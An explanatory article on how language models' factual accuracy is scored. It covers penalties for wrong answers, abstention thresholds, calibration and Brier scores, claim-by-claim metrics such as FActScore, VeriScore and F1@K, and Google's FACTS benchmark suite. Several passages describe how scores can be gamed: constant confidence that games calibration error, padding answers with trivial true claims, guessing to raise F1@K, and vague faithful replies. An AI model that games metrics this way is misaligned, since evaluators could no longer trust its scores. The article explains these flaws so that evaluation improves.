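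Each table cell shows the score per 100 questions, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Net score, no rubric | Accuracy, told always to guess | Net score, told the equivalent of a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
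| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Without a rubric, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. But it also reduced wrong answers (accuracy minus net score). GPT-5's fell from 44 to 14 per 100 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 30 to 20.

With an open rubric, the safeguard raised all the scores, but the gains in the "always guess" column come from a different procedure. A model that must always answer can't decline when its two answers disagree, so it picks the better one. The case for open rubrics is that a developer can use both procedures and let the instructions determine which one applies.

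Even without the safeguard, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so caution, and not just ignorance, had lowered its ordinary accuracy score.

The same thing happened in a comparison of two smaller OpenAI models. With no rubric, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5 mini, 20.6% to 16.0%, but it answered 76.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5 mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to guess, GPT-5 mini was more accurate, 21.8% to 20.2%.

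Those results also suggest that GPT-5 mini was right to decline some questions. When told to guess, it gave about 6 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 56 more wrong ones. Its extra guesses were correct only about 9% of the time, so a penalty of just over a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would have been enough to make declining the better choice.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

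In almost every case, the four frontier models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too many. Without the safeguard, they all had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 also means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were correct, even though the instructions said to answer only with at least 75% confidence.

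Smaller models barely respond to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave the same kind of instructions to 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the models declined to answer 5.5 percentage points less often on average, although a higher threshold should make them decline more often.

The prompt's wording affected abstention much more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might well have concluded that the models were following the rule.

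Moon also tried giving the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They still mostly ignored the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring it. One larger model, Qwen3-14B, did much better on this exercise (0.46), but its abstentions on real questions rose by only 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

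Other experiments had similar results. Moon reports that in a study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. *I-CALM* (2026), which tests whether stating payoffs can make deployed models more careful, found that the reward for abstaining affected models far more than the penalty for errors. Open rubrics can measure whether a model adjusts to the stakes, but stating the stakes doesn't ensure that it will.

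### Calibration error and the Brier score

A threshold is useful only if a model's confidence is a good guide to how often it is right. When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, are correct.

To calculate calibration error, evaluators typically group answers by stated confidence and find the gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average, over individual answers, of the squared difference between the confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

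The table shows four imaginary models that are each asked ten questions. In the last two columns, each model answers only when its stated confidence is above the threshold for that column's penalty.

| Model | Right answers known | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% on every question | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
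| B | 8 | 80% on every question | 0 | 0.16 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 100% on every question | 20 points | 0.20 | 6 | −10 |
| D | 2 | 100% on the two it knows, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither calibration error nor the Brier score can replace accuracy. Model A is perfectly calibrated but answers only two of ten questions correctly. The correct answers each add (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to its Brier total, and the wrong ones add 0.2² = 0.04 each. The total is 1.6, or 0.16 per question. Model B has the same calibration error and Brier score but answers four times as many questions correctly. Model D answers no more questions correctly than A, yet its Brier score is perfect because it gives its right answers a confidence of 1 and its wrong answers a confidence of 0.

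Calibration error is also easy to game. A model whose stated confidence always equals its average accuracy, as with A and B, gets a perfect score without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score at least rewards D for making that distinction, and a model can't improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its confidence.

The Brier score is closely related to the penalties because it covers every threshold at once. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, and the model answers whenever its confidence is above *t*. A perfect chooser with the same answers would decline only the wrong ones. Averaged over all values of *t* from 0 to 1, the model falls short of the perfect chooser by half its Brier score per question. For model A, that gap is 0.08 points.

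Calibration results for frontier models have been poor. Humanity's Last Exam asks models to state their confidence, and Kalai and colleagues report that most had calibration errors above 70% when no model had reached 30% accuracy, so they were typically very confident and wrong. Those figures are now old, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% accuracy, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2. The negative scores under open rubrics date from February 2026, which is more recent than the calibration figures, and they show that models are overconfident when choosing which questions to answer.

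Newer models may be better at choosing when to answer. On AA-Omniscience, about 87% of Fable 5.2's attempts and 93% of Carbon's are correct, leaving out partly correct answers. But the questions are different and the instructions don't give a threshold, so this isn't a direct test of calibration.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's 2023 tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In the small models that Moon studied, training on human or model preferences between answers increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about nine points and left accuracy almost unchanged.

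Developers can correct a model's confidence afterwards, but the correction may not carry over to new questions. Moon had models assess their own answers, converted the assessments into calibrated probabilities and applied the threshold in software. At a threshold of 50%, this beat the "I abstain" instruction when the calibration data came from the same mix of questions as the test. But when Moon calibrated on one trivia set, TriviaQA, and tested on another, PopQA, the models did worse at a threshold of 75% than if they had never answered.

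### Objections to penalizing wrong answers

Any single penalty for wrong answers is arbitrary, because making up the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while overstating an elevator's load limit could kill someone. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a stated penalty can be arbitrary and still be fair, since every model is given the rules. One model could be the best at every stated threshold. If the penalty is hidden, each model has to use a single level of caution, and no level suits every penalty. This is a good defense of open rubrics as a test, but it doesn't help a user choose a model. Publishing the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers is more useful for that, because readers can apply their own penalty, as in the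 comparison of Fable 5.2 and Carbon.

The *Nature* paper acknowledges that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could follow open rubrics perfectly and still guess too much in an ordinary chat, so tests without a stated penalty are still needed.

Another objection is that a program that never answers scores zero, which can be a good result. At a penalty of 3, it would have beaten both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, whose scores on the original version of AA-Omniscience are about −1 and −4. That ranking is reasonable if each error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, because a user who can't check the answers would then be better off without them. But the zero shouldn't be treated as evidence of knowledge. Testing at several penalties, including zero, prevents this mistake, because the score at a penalty of zero is simply accuracy, and the silent program's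 accuracy is 0%.

Users may also prefer a guess marked as uncertain to no answer. Someone trying to remember a philosopher's name can easily check "I'm not sure, but it might be Carl Ginet", whereas "I don't know" is no help. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting answers into correct, wrong and declined is too simple, but point out that some people ignore warnings about low confidence. Withholding the guess may be safer for those people.

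The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer less when the model reports low confidence in it. A wrong answer adds only 0.09 at 30% confidence, compared with 1 at complete confidence. This works well when the model states a number, but most hedges in ordinary language don't include one, and graders may not agree on which replies are refusals. When Moon's models had no set phrase for abstaining, they declined in the first sentence of 12.7% of their replies. The model that graded them counted another 7.7% as abstentions, so the abstention rate could be about 13% or 20%, depending on the grading rule.

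## How is the factual accuracy of a long answer scored?

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. FActScore and similar metrics therefore grade a long answer claim by claim.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist:

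> Ines Calloway (born 1931) was a Scottish botanist. She taught at the University of Glasgow for twenty years and discovered two species of moss. Her lectures were a lantern in the fog.

The first step is to split the text into atomic claims, and the second is to make each claim understandable by itself. For example, "she taught at the University of Glasgow" becomes "Ines Calloway taught at the University of Glasgow", because a search for evidence needs the name. In the third step, a program looks up each claim in Wikipedia or a search engine. It might find only an obituary, which describes a Scottish botanist born in 1931 who taught at Glasgow from 1960 to 1972. A language model or a person then labels each claim by comparing it with that evidence.

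| Claim | Obituary | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Calloway was born in 1931 | Agrees | Supported |
| Calloway was Scottish | Agrees | Supported |
| Calloway was a botanist | Agrees | Supported |
| Calloway taught at the University of Glasgow | Agrees | Supported |
| Calloway taught there for twenty years | Gives twelve years | Contradicted |
| Calloway discovered two species of moss | Doesn't mention it | Not enough evidence |

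The last step is to turn the labels into a score. Four of the six claims are supported, so the biography's factual precision is 67%.

The precision score depends on how the text is split into claims. If the fourth and fifth claims are kept as one claim, "taught at Glasgow for twenty years", three of five claims are supported and precision falls to 60%. If the lantern counts as a claim, no source will support it, and precision is four out of seven, or 57%.

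### Precision alone: FActScore

FActScore is the average precision of a model's answers, leaving out the prompts the model declines to answer. It rests on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because they fit these assumptions fairly well.

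FActScore asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Software split each biography into claims, freelancers corrected the splits, and a second group labeled the claims, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, but most later metrics are still based on this procedure.

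The labels also included "irrelevant", for claims that had nothing to do with the request or that depended on an earlier false claim. The published percentages imply that these claims lowered a system's score just as unsupported claims did. Excluding them would have raised PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%, because it often copied search results into the biography whether or not they were relevant.

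Min and colleagues automated the labeling to save money, using a language model that reads retrieved Wikipedia passages. For each system, the best version's score was within two percentage points of the human score. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is a newer open-source implementation.

Precision doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision in the automated test, but GPT-4's biographies contained 61 claims on average and ChatGPT's 37, so GPT-4 gave about 60% more correct facts. A model could score 100% by stating a single safe fact. Min and colleagues also found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. They recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of prompts the model declined alongside the score.

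### Adding recall: SAFE, VeriScore and F1@K

SAFE, a method from 2024, extended claim checking beyond biographies by using Google Search as the source. It adds steps that rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. The same work introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts written by GPT-4 to elicit long factual answers on 38 topics. It also introduced F1@K, a score that rewards an answer for containing enough correct facts.

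If an answer has *T* claims, of which *S* are supported, and *K* is the number of supported claims that counts as enough, then:

- precision: *P* = *S* / *T*
- recall: *R* = min(1, *S* / *K*)
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or zero if no claim is supported

Consider a short answer, A, and a long answer, B, to the same question.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 80 |
| Supported | 18 | 64 |
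| Unsupported | 2 | 16 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F1@K with *K* = 18 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| F1@K with *K* = 64 | 0.43 | 0.89 |

A scores higher when the target *K* is 18 facts, and B scores much higher when it is 64. Raising *K* from 20 to 21 is enough to reverse the ranking. Whatever *K* is, B contains 16 unsupported claims and A contains two. If all of those are false and each subtracts *k* points, as in the penalties for short answers, B scores higher only when *k* is below about 3.3.

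F1@K can also reward guessing. When an answer has no more than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*). If the answer has fewer than *K*, adding a claim raises the expected score when that claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current F1@K. With *K* = 64, answer A would gain from adding any claim with a better than 21% chance of being supported. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, another claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the existing claims are on average.

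Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) adopted F1@K for *VERISCORE*, a metric that extracts only verifiable claims. They define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. *VERISCORE* would therefore exclude the claim about the lantern in Calloway's biography. The extraction program also reads the neighboring sentences, so it can replace "she" with a name without a separate rewriting step. *VERISCORE* then searches Google for each claim and passes up to ten results to a model, which judges the claim.

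Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. But to save time, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, and that check might have removed some of the claims the raters objected to.

VeriScore sets *K* for each type of prompt to the median number of claims that the tested models produce. The median was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. A model's recall therefore depends on how much other models write. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 8.6 sentences per response and had a VeriScore of 43.5, while the other averaged 16.0 sentences and scored 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the shorter answers' lower recall, but they add that it is debatable whether longer answers should always be preferred.

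When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) changed the group of models used to calculate *K*, F1@K shifted by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Their paper, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, therefore fixes *K* in advance. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 and sets *K* to the median number of supported claims rather than of all extracted claims. The choice between these counts matters a lot for weak models. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, biographies by Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27.6 claims, of which only 12.0 were supported.

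### Which facts should the answer contain?

F1@K counts all supported claims equally, so an answer can reach *K* with minor details and still leave out what the reader most needed to know. To measure such omissions, an evaluator needs a list of the facts a good answer would contain.

Most questions have no complete list of relevant facts, but Santillana (2026) found an exception in Formula 1 motor racing. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* asks models to explain decisions such as when a driver stopped for new tires. The models receive the race data, which also provide an exact list of the relevant facts, including the laps on which the drivers stopped and whether the decision worked.

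In Portuguese, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six models, 0.887, but it stated only 46% of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1 score, 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.815, stated 84% of the facts and had the highest F1 score, 0.83. Grok made 4.3 claims per answer and Claude made 11.7. Precision clearly favored the shorter answers here, although Grok's precision was only 0.001 higher than GPT-5.5's. In English, Grok stated 84% of the facts and had the highest F1 score.

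When Santillana told five of the models, in English, to state every fact they could support, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

For open-ended questions, the list has to come from somewhere else. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build one automatically. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (*r*) and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic (*s*). The importance of a fact is

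α(*r* − 1)/4 + β(*s* − 1)/4

where α and β set the weight of each rating. The program can keep the whole list or only the most important facts. Another model call decides which of them the answer states or clearly implies. Ordinary recall is the share of listed facts that the answer covers, while importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

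Suppose α and β are both 1 and the list for Ines Calloway has three facts: she was a botanist (importance 2), she taught at Glasgow (1.5), and she died in Perth (0.5). An answer that leaves out one fact covers two of the three, so its ordinary recall is 67%. Its weighted recall is 88% (3.5 out of 4) if the missing fact is her death in Perth, but 50% (2 out of 4) if the missing fact is that she was a botanist.

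Jafari and colleagues tested six models, all fairly small or old by 2026 standards. The table gives scores for three of them on LongFact and on LongForm, a set of more varied writing requests, with all facts weighted equally.

| Model | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongForm precision | LongForm recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
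| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 8.5% |

Models did much better on precision than on recall on LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The paper's conclusion that models do much better on precision therefore does not hold on LongFact. Making more claims was an inefficient way to raise recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list and GPT-4o mini made about five, but Gemini's recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower.

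The models covered the few most important facts better than the full list. This makes low recall less worrying, because a reader could do without some of the missing facts. But the quality of the list depends on the retrieved documents, and a language model assigned the importance ratings, which may be wrong.

### Coverage and contradiction in FACTS Multimodal

For FACTS Multimodal, the part of Google's FACTS suite that has roughly 1,500 questions about images, human annotators listed the relevant facts for each question and marked some as essential. A model then checks whether each answer includes the essential facts (coverage) and whether it avoids contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge (no contradiction). An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

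Gemini models covered the essential facts more often, while most of the GPT models contradicted the reference less often. We can use the scores that Cheng and colleagues published to calculate how often each model missed essential facts and how often it contradicted the reference.

| Share of answers | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 68.4% | 59.9% | 57.8% |
| No contradiction | 57.3% | 64.7% | 32.0% |
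| Passed both (accuracy) | 46.1% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| Covered the essentials but contradicted something (derived) | 22.3% | 15.8% | 32.1% |
| Contradicted nothing but missed essentials (derived) | 11.2% | 20.6% | 6.3% |
| Failed both (derived) | 20.4% | 19.5% | 35.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are too close to rank on accuracy, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points each way, but they make different mistakes. When Gemini failed only one test, it had usually included the essential facts but also said something false. GPT-5 more often said nothing false but left out something essential. This pattern could arise if Gemini's answers are longer, since each extra sentence can add an essential fact or an error.

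The pattern doesn't hold for every OpenAI model. The older o3 scored 62.2% on coverage and 55.7% on no-contradiction, which is closer to Gemini's profile than to GPT-5's.

The no-contradiction test is strict. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the color of the artist's signature, which wasn't one of those facts, as white instead of black. The coverage test may be more lenient. Cheng and colleagues set the pass mark at half the essential facts when they compared the automatic verdicts with human ones.

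### Wrong claims or wrong answers?

The gap between the error rate per claim and the error rate per answer grows with the length of the answer. If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 2% wrong claims and 30 claims per answer, this is 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45%.

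Errors are rarely independent. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many facts wrong at once. In 100 answers of 30 claims each, a 2% error rate means 60 wrong claims. If they all fall in two completely wrong answers, 2% of the answers contain an error, but if no answer has more than one wrong claim, 60% do.

OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published for the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives both rates for four models. The last column below shows how many responses would contain an error of any size if errors were independent.

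| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if independent (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The published response rates are far below the derived ones, partly because they count only major errors and probably also because errors cluster in the same responses. The 4.8% figure therefore understates the share of GPT-5's responses with any mistake. The choice of rate also changes how large the improvement looks. o3's error rate is 2.8 times that of GPT-5 (thinking) when counted by claim and 4.6 times when counted by response.

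For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, the improvement looks much smaller by response than by claim. OpenAI tested it on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. Suppose, for example, that an older model makes 30 claims per response and 2% of them are wrong. If a newer model cuts the share of wrong claims by 23% but makes about 37 claims per response, its responses will contain an error almost as often.

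OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) measures both rates on three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations with flagged errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

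Rates from different system cards may not be comparable, even for the same model. In the earlier chart, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 lists these rates as 1.1% and 7.3%, according to the news site Aigazine. If Aigazine copied the figures correctly, the first rate fell by about three quarters while the second rose by about half. The model's name stayed the same, so a change in the prompts or the grading most likely explains the difference.

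### Padding with trivial claims

Adding true but uninformative claims can raise an answer's precision. If Calloway's biography added that she was a person and that Glasgow is a city, six of its eight claims would be supported, and its precision would rise from 67% to 75%.

The metric can also add padding. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the sentence is true, the model gets credit for four facts. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim.

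Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out claims that were true but did not address the prompt. Such claims appeared in about two fifths of the biographies from each model that wrote at length. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual requests.

Those drops are probably too large, because the filter also removed useful claims. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that the filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Without a filter, though, training a model to produce supported claims may reward it for filler.

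OpenAI uses a different correction for HealthBench, which grades health answers against a list of criteria. Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. On the version for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0. The adjustment is simple to apply, but it penalizes padding and necessary warnings equally.

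### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims one at a time can miss a false impression created by several true ones. Suppose Calloway's biography said that the university discovered fraud in her department in 1972 and that she left the same year. If she had retired, both claims could still be true and get a perfect precision score, even though many readers would conclude that she was involved in the fraud.

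Omission can have a similar effect. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England. It opens by stating that she was queen, then describes how she lost her place in the line of succession and was declared illegitimate, but never explains how she regained her place. Each claim can be scored as correct even though the biography leaves out the turning point of her story.

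One possible fix is to keep connected claims together. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence stating that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without finding any evidence that one led to the other. If the sentence stays whole, the checker has to verify the connection too. But search results seldom state such connections outright, so more claims are left without a clear verdict.

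Lists of essential facts can expose the omission in Mary's biography if they include her return to the succession. They help less with the insinuation about Calloway, unless they include the real reason she left. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit text containing deliberate or implied deception.

### Unsupported claims are not always false

An unsupported claim may be false, or the search may just have failed to find evidence for it. Calloway could well have discovered two species of moss that her obituary didn't mention. FActScore and VeriScore would both count that claim against the model, just as they would count the claim that gives the wrong number of years at Glasgow.

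Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for nearly all the rest. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so 45% of the claims would be unsupported, although the search results contradicted only about one in sixteen of those. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the search results mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together.

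The source used to check claims can affect the score more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the models' ranking changed. The Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported.

This may explain some differences between papers. Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 35% on biographies when Amatya and colleagues used web search, but only 8% when Jafari and colleagues used passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The two papers asked about different people and used different procedures, so the source is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Neither number should be read as the share of the model's claims that are true.

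Even with web search, the "unsupported" label was often wrong. Amatya and colleagues checked a sample of claims by hand. Where both human checkers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. True precision was therefore probably higher than VeriScore's estimate.

A simple fix is to report contradicted claims separately from claims that lack enough evidence. Jafari and colleagues do this and find that "not supported" is the largest category for every model and dataset. They also find that contradictions are most common in biographies, where a wrong birth year is easy to catch. A high contradiction rate is much better evidence of false statements than a high unsupported rate.

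OpenAI's recent system cards appear to take the opposite approach to VeriScore. Their grader searches the web for factual errors, and the published error rate is the share of claims in which it finds one. A claim that the grader can neither confirm nor refute probably counts as correct. The same answers could in principle have an error rate of 1% on this measure and an unsupported rate of 45% on VeriScore.

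## Does a model that stays true to a document also know the facts?

Often it doesn't. On the FACTS Leaderboard of December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% when it had to work from a supplied document, but answered 30.7% of questions correctly from memory. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.1% correctly from memory, the fourth-best result among 15 models, but scored 36.2% on documents, which was second to last.

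FACTS is a suite of four benchmarks from Google. In each, the model relies on a different source of information: a document (Grounding), its own memory (Parametric), web search (Search) or an image (Multimodal). The table shows accuracy for seven of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
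| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% | 41.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |

o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus have almost the same average, and they are also close on Search and Multimodal. But o3 is 26 points behind on Grounding and 26 points ahead on Parametric. Someone who needs summaries of contracts should prefer Opus, and someone who needs answers without any documents should prefer o3. The average gives no hint of this.

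### The four parts of FACTS

For Grounding, human writers paired a document from the web with a request for a summary, a rewrite or an answer to a question, and told the model to use only the document. They avoided requests that call for creativity, expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, so a failure is more likely to mean that the model didn't stay true to the document.

Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade each response separately, and the score is the average of their verdicts. A response fails if even one informative claim in it has no support in the document, so a response with thirty supported sentences and one unsupported claim scores the same as one that is entirely made up.

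A model could score well under this rule by saying as little as possible. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This reply is faithful to the report but useless. The graders therefore also decide whether each response properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, they mark it ineligible and it counts as inaccurate, however faithful it is.

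The Grounding score thus combines faithfulness with a minimum of usefulness. The paper reports only each model's combined score, so o3's 36.2% could reflect unsupported additions, evasive answers or both.

Parametric is the closed-book test of facts from Wikipedia, and only its plain accuracy counts here. Search has 1,884 questions from four sources:

- 328 questions by human writers, who checked that no single search would turn up the answer on the first page;
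- 932 Wikipedia questions with an extra step, so that "What is the birthplace of John Lennon?" becomes a question about Yoko Ono's spouse;
- 268 questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, such as one asking for the sum of three boxers' birth years (5,821);
- 356 questions built from chains of links in Google's database of facts, such as one asking for the earliest film written by the creator of "The Sopranos" ("Grave of the Vampire").

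Every model uses the same Brave search tool, so no company benefits from having a better search engine. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compares the final answer with the answer key but doesn't check where the answer came from.

Multimodal, which requires an answer to cover the essential facts without contradicting anything, often tests a model's knowledge as well as its ability to interpret images. One question shows a small brown butterfly and asks for its genus. The model must already know the name *Racta*, because it can't get the name from the picture alone.

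The overall FACTS Score is the plain average of the four accuracies, so each part counts for a quarter, however many questions it has. Scores vary much more on Parametric, where they range from 15.8% to 76.4% (about 61 points), than on Search, where they range from 60.0% to 83.8% (about 24 points). Differences in memory therefore affect the overall ranking far more than differences in searching.

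If we leave out Parametric and average the other three parts, GPT-5 mini rises from 12th place to sixth. This matters for anyone who will always give the model documents or a search tool.

### Does a good rank on one part predict a good rank on another?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations below are calculated from the published accuracies. Those involving Search leave out Claude 4.5 Sonnet because the paper gives its Search accuracy as 74.5% in one table and 69.8% in another.

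| Pair | Rank correlation (derived) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding and Parametric | 0.28 | 15 |
| Grounding and Multimodal | 0.54 | 15 |
| Parametric and Multimodal | 0.54 | 15 |
| Grounding and Search | 0.00 | 14 |
| Parametric and Search | 0.25 | 14 |
| Search and Multimodal | −0.06 | 14 |

How well a model ranks at staying true to a document is a poor guide to how well it ranks at recalling facts from memory. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.28 across 15 models. If the rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.52 in either direction roughly one time in 20, so 0.28 is compatible with no relationship. It is also compatible with a moderate one. Models from the same company tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 15 unrelated models.

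The correlation of 0.28 between Grounding and Parametric doesn't depend on one odd model. It stays fairly weak without o3 (0.41) and without the two Gemini 2.5 models (0.18).

The correlations with Search depend much more on which models are included. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash raises the correlation between Grounding and Search from 0.00 to 0.52, and the correlation between Parametric and Search from 0.25 to 0.48. These two models had the highest Grounding scores but were near the bottom on Search.

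How Google chose the Search questions may partly explain this. To ensure that the questions required searching, the researchers removed every one that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without it. Flash therefore had to look up every answer, while other models could sometimes rely on memory, and Flash came last. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have similar gaps in its knowledge. The table is decent evidence that memory and faithfulness are separate skills, but not convincing evidence that faithfulness and searching are unrelated.

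### A newer model can be better on one part and worse on another

Google DeepMind's leaderboard announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), highlights the progress from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The error rate fell by 55% on Search and by 35% on Parametric. But accuracy on Grounding fell from 74.2% to 69.0%, so errors rose by about a fifth. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy on Multimodal hardly changed.

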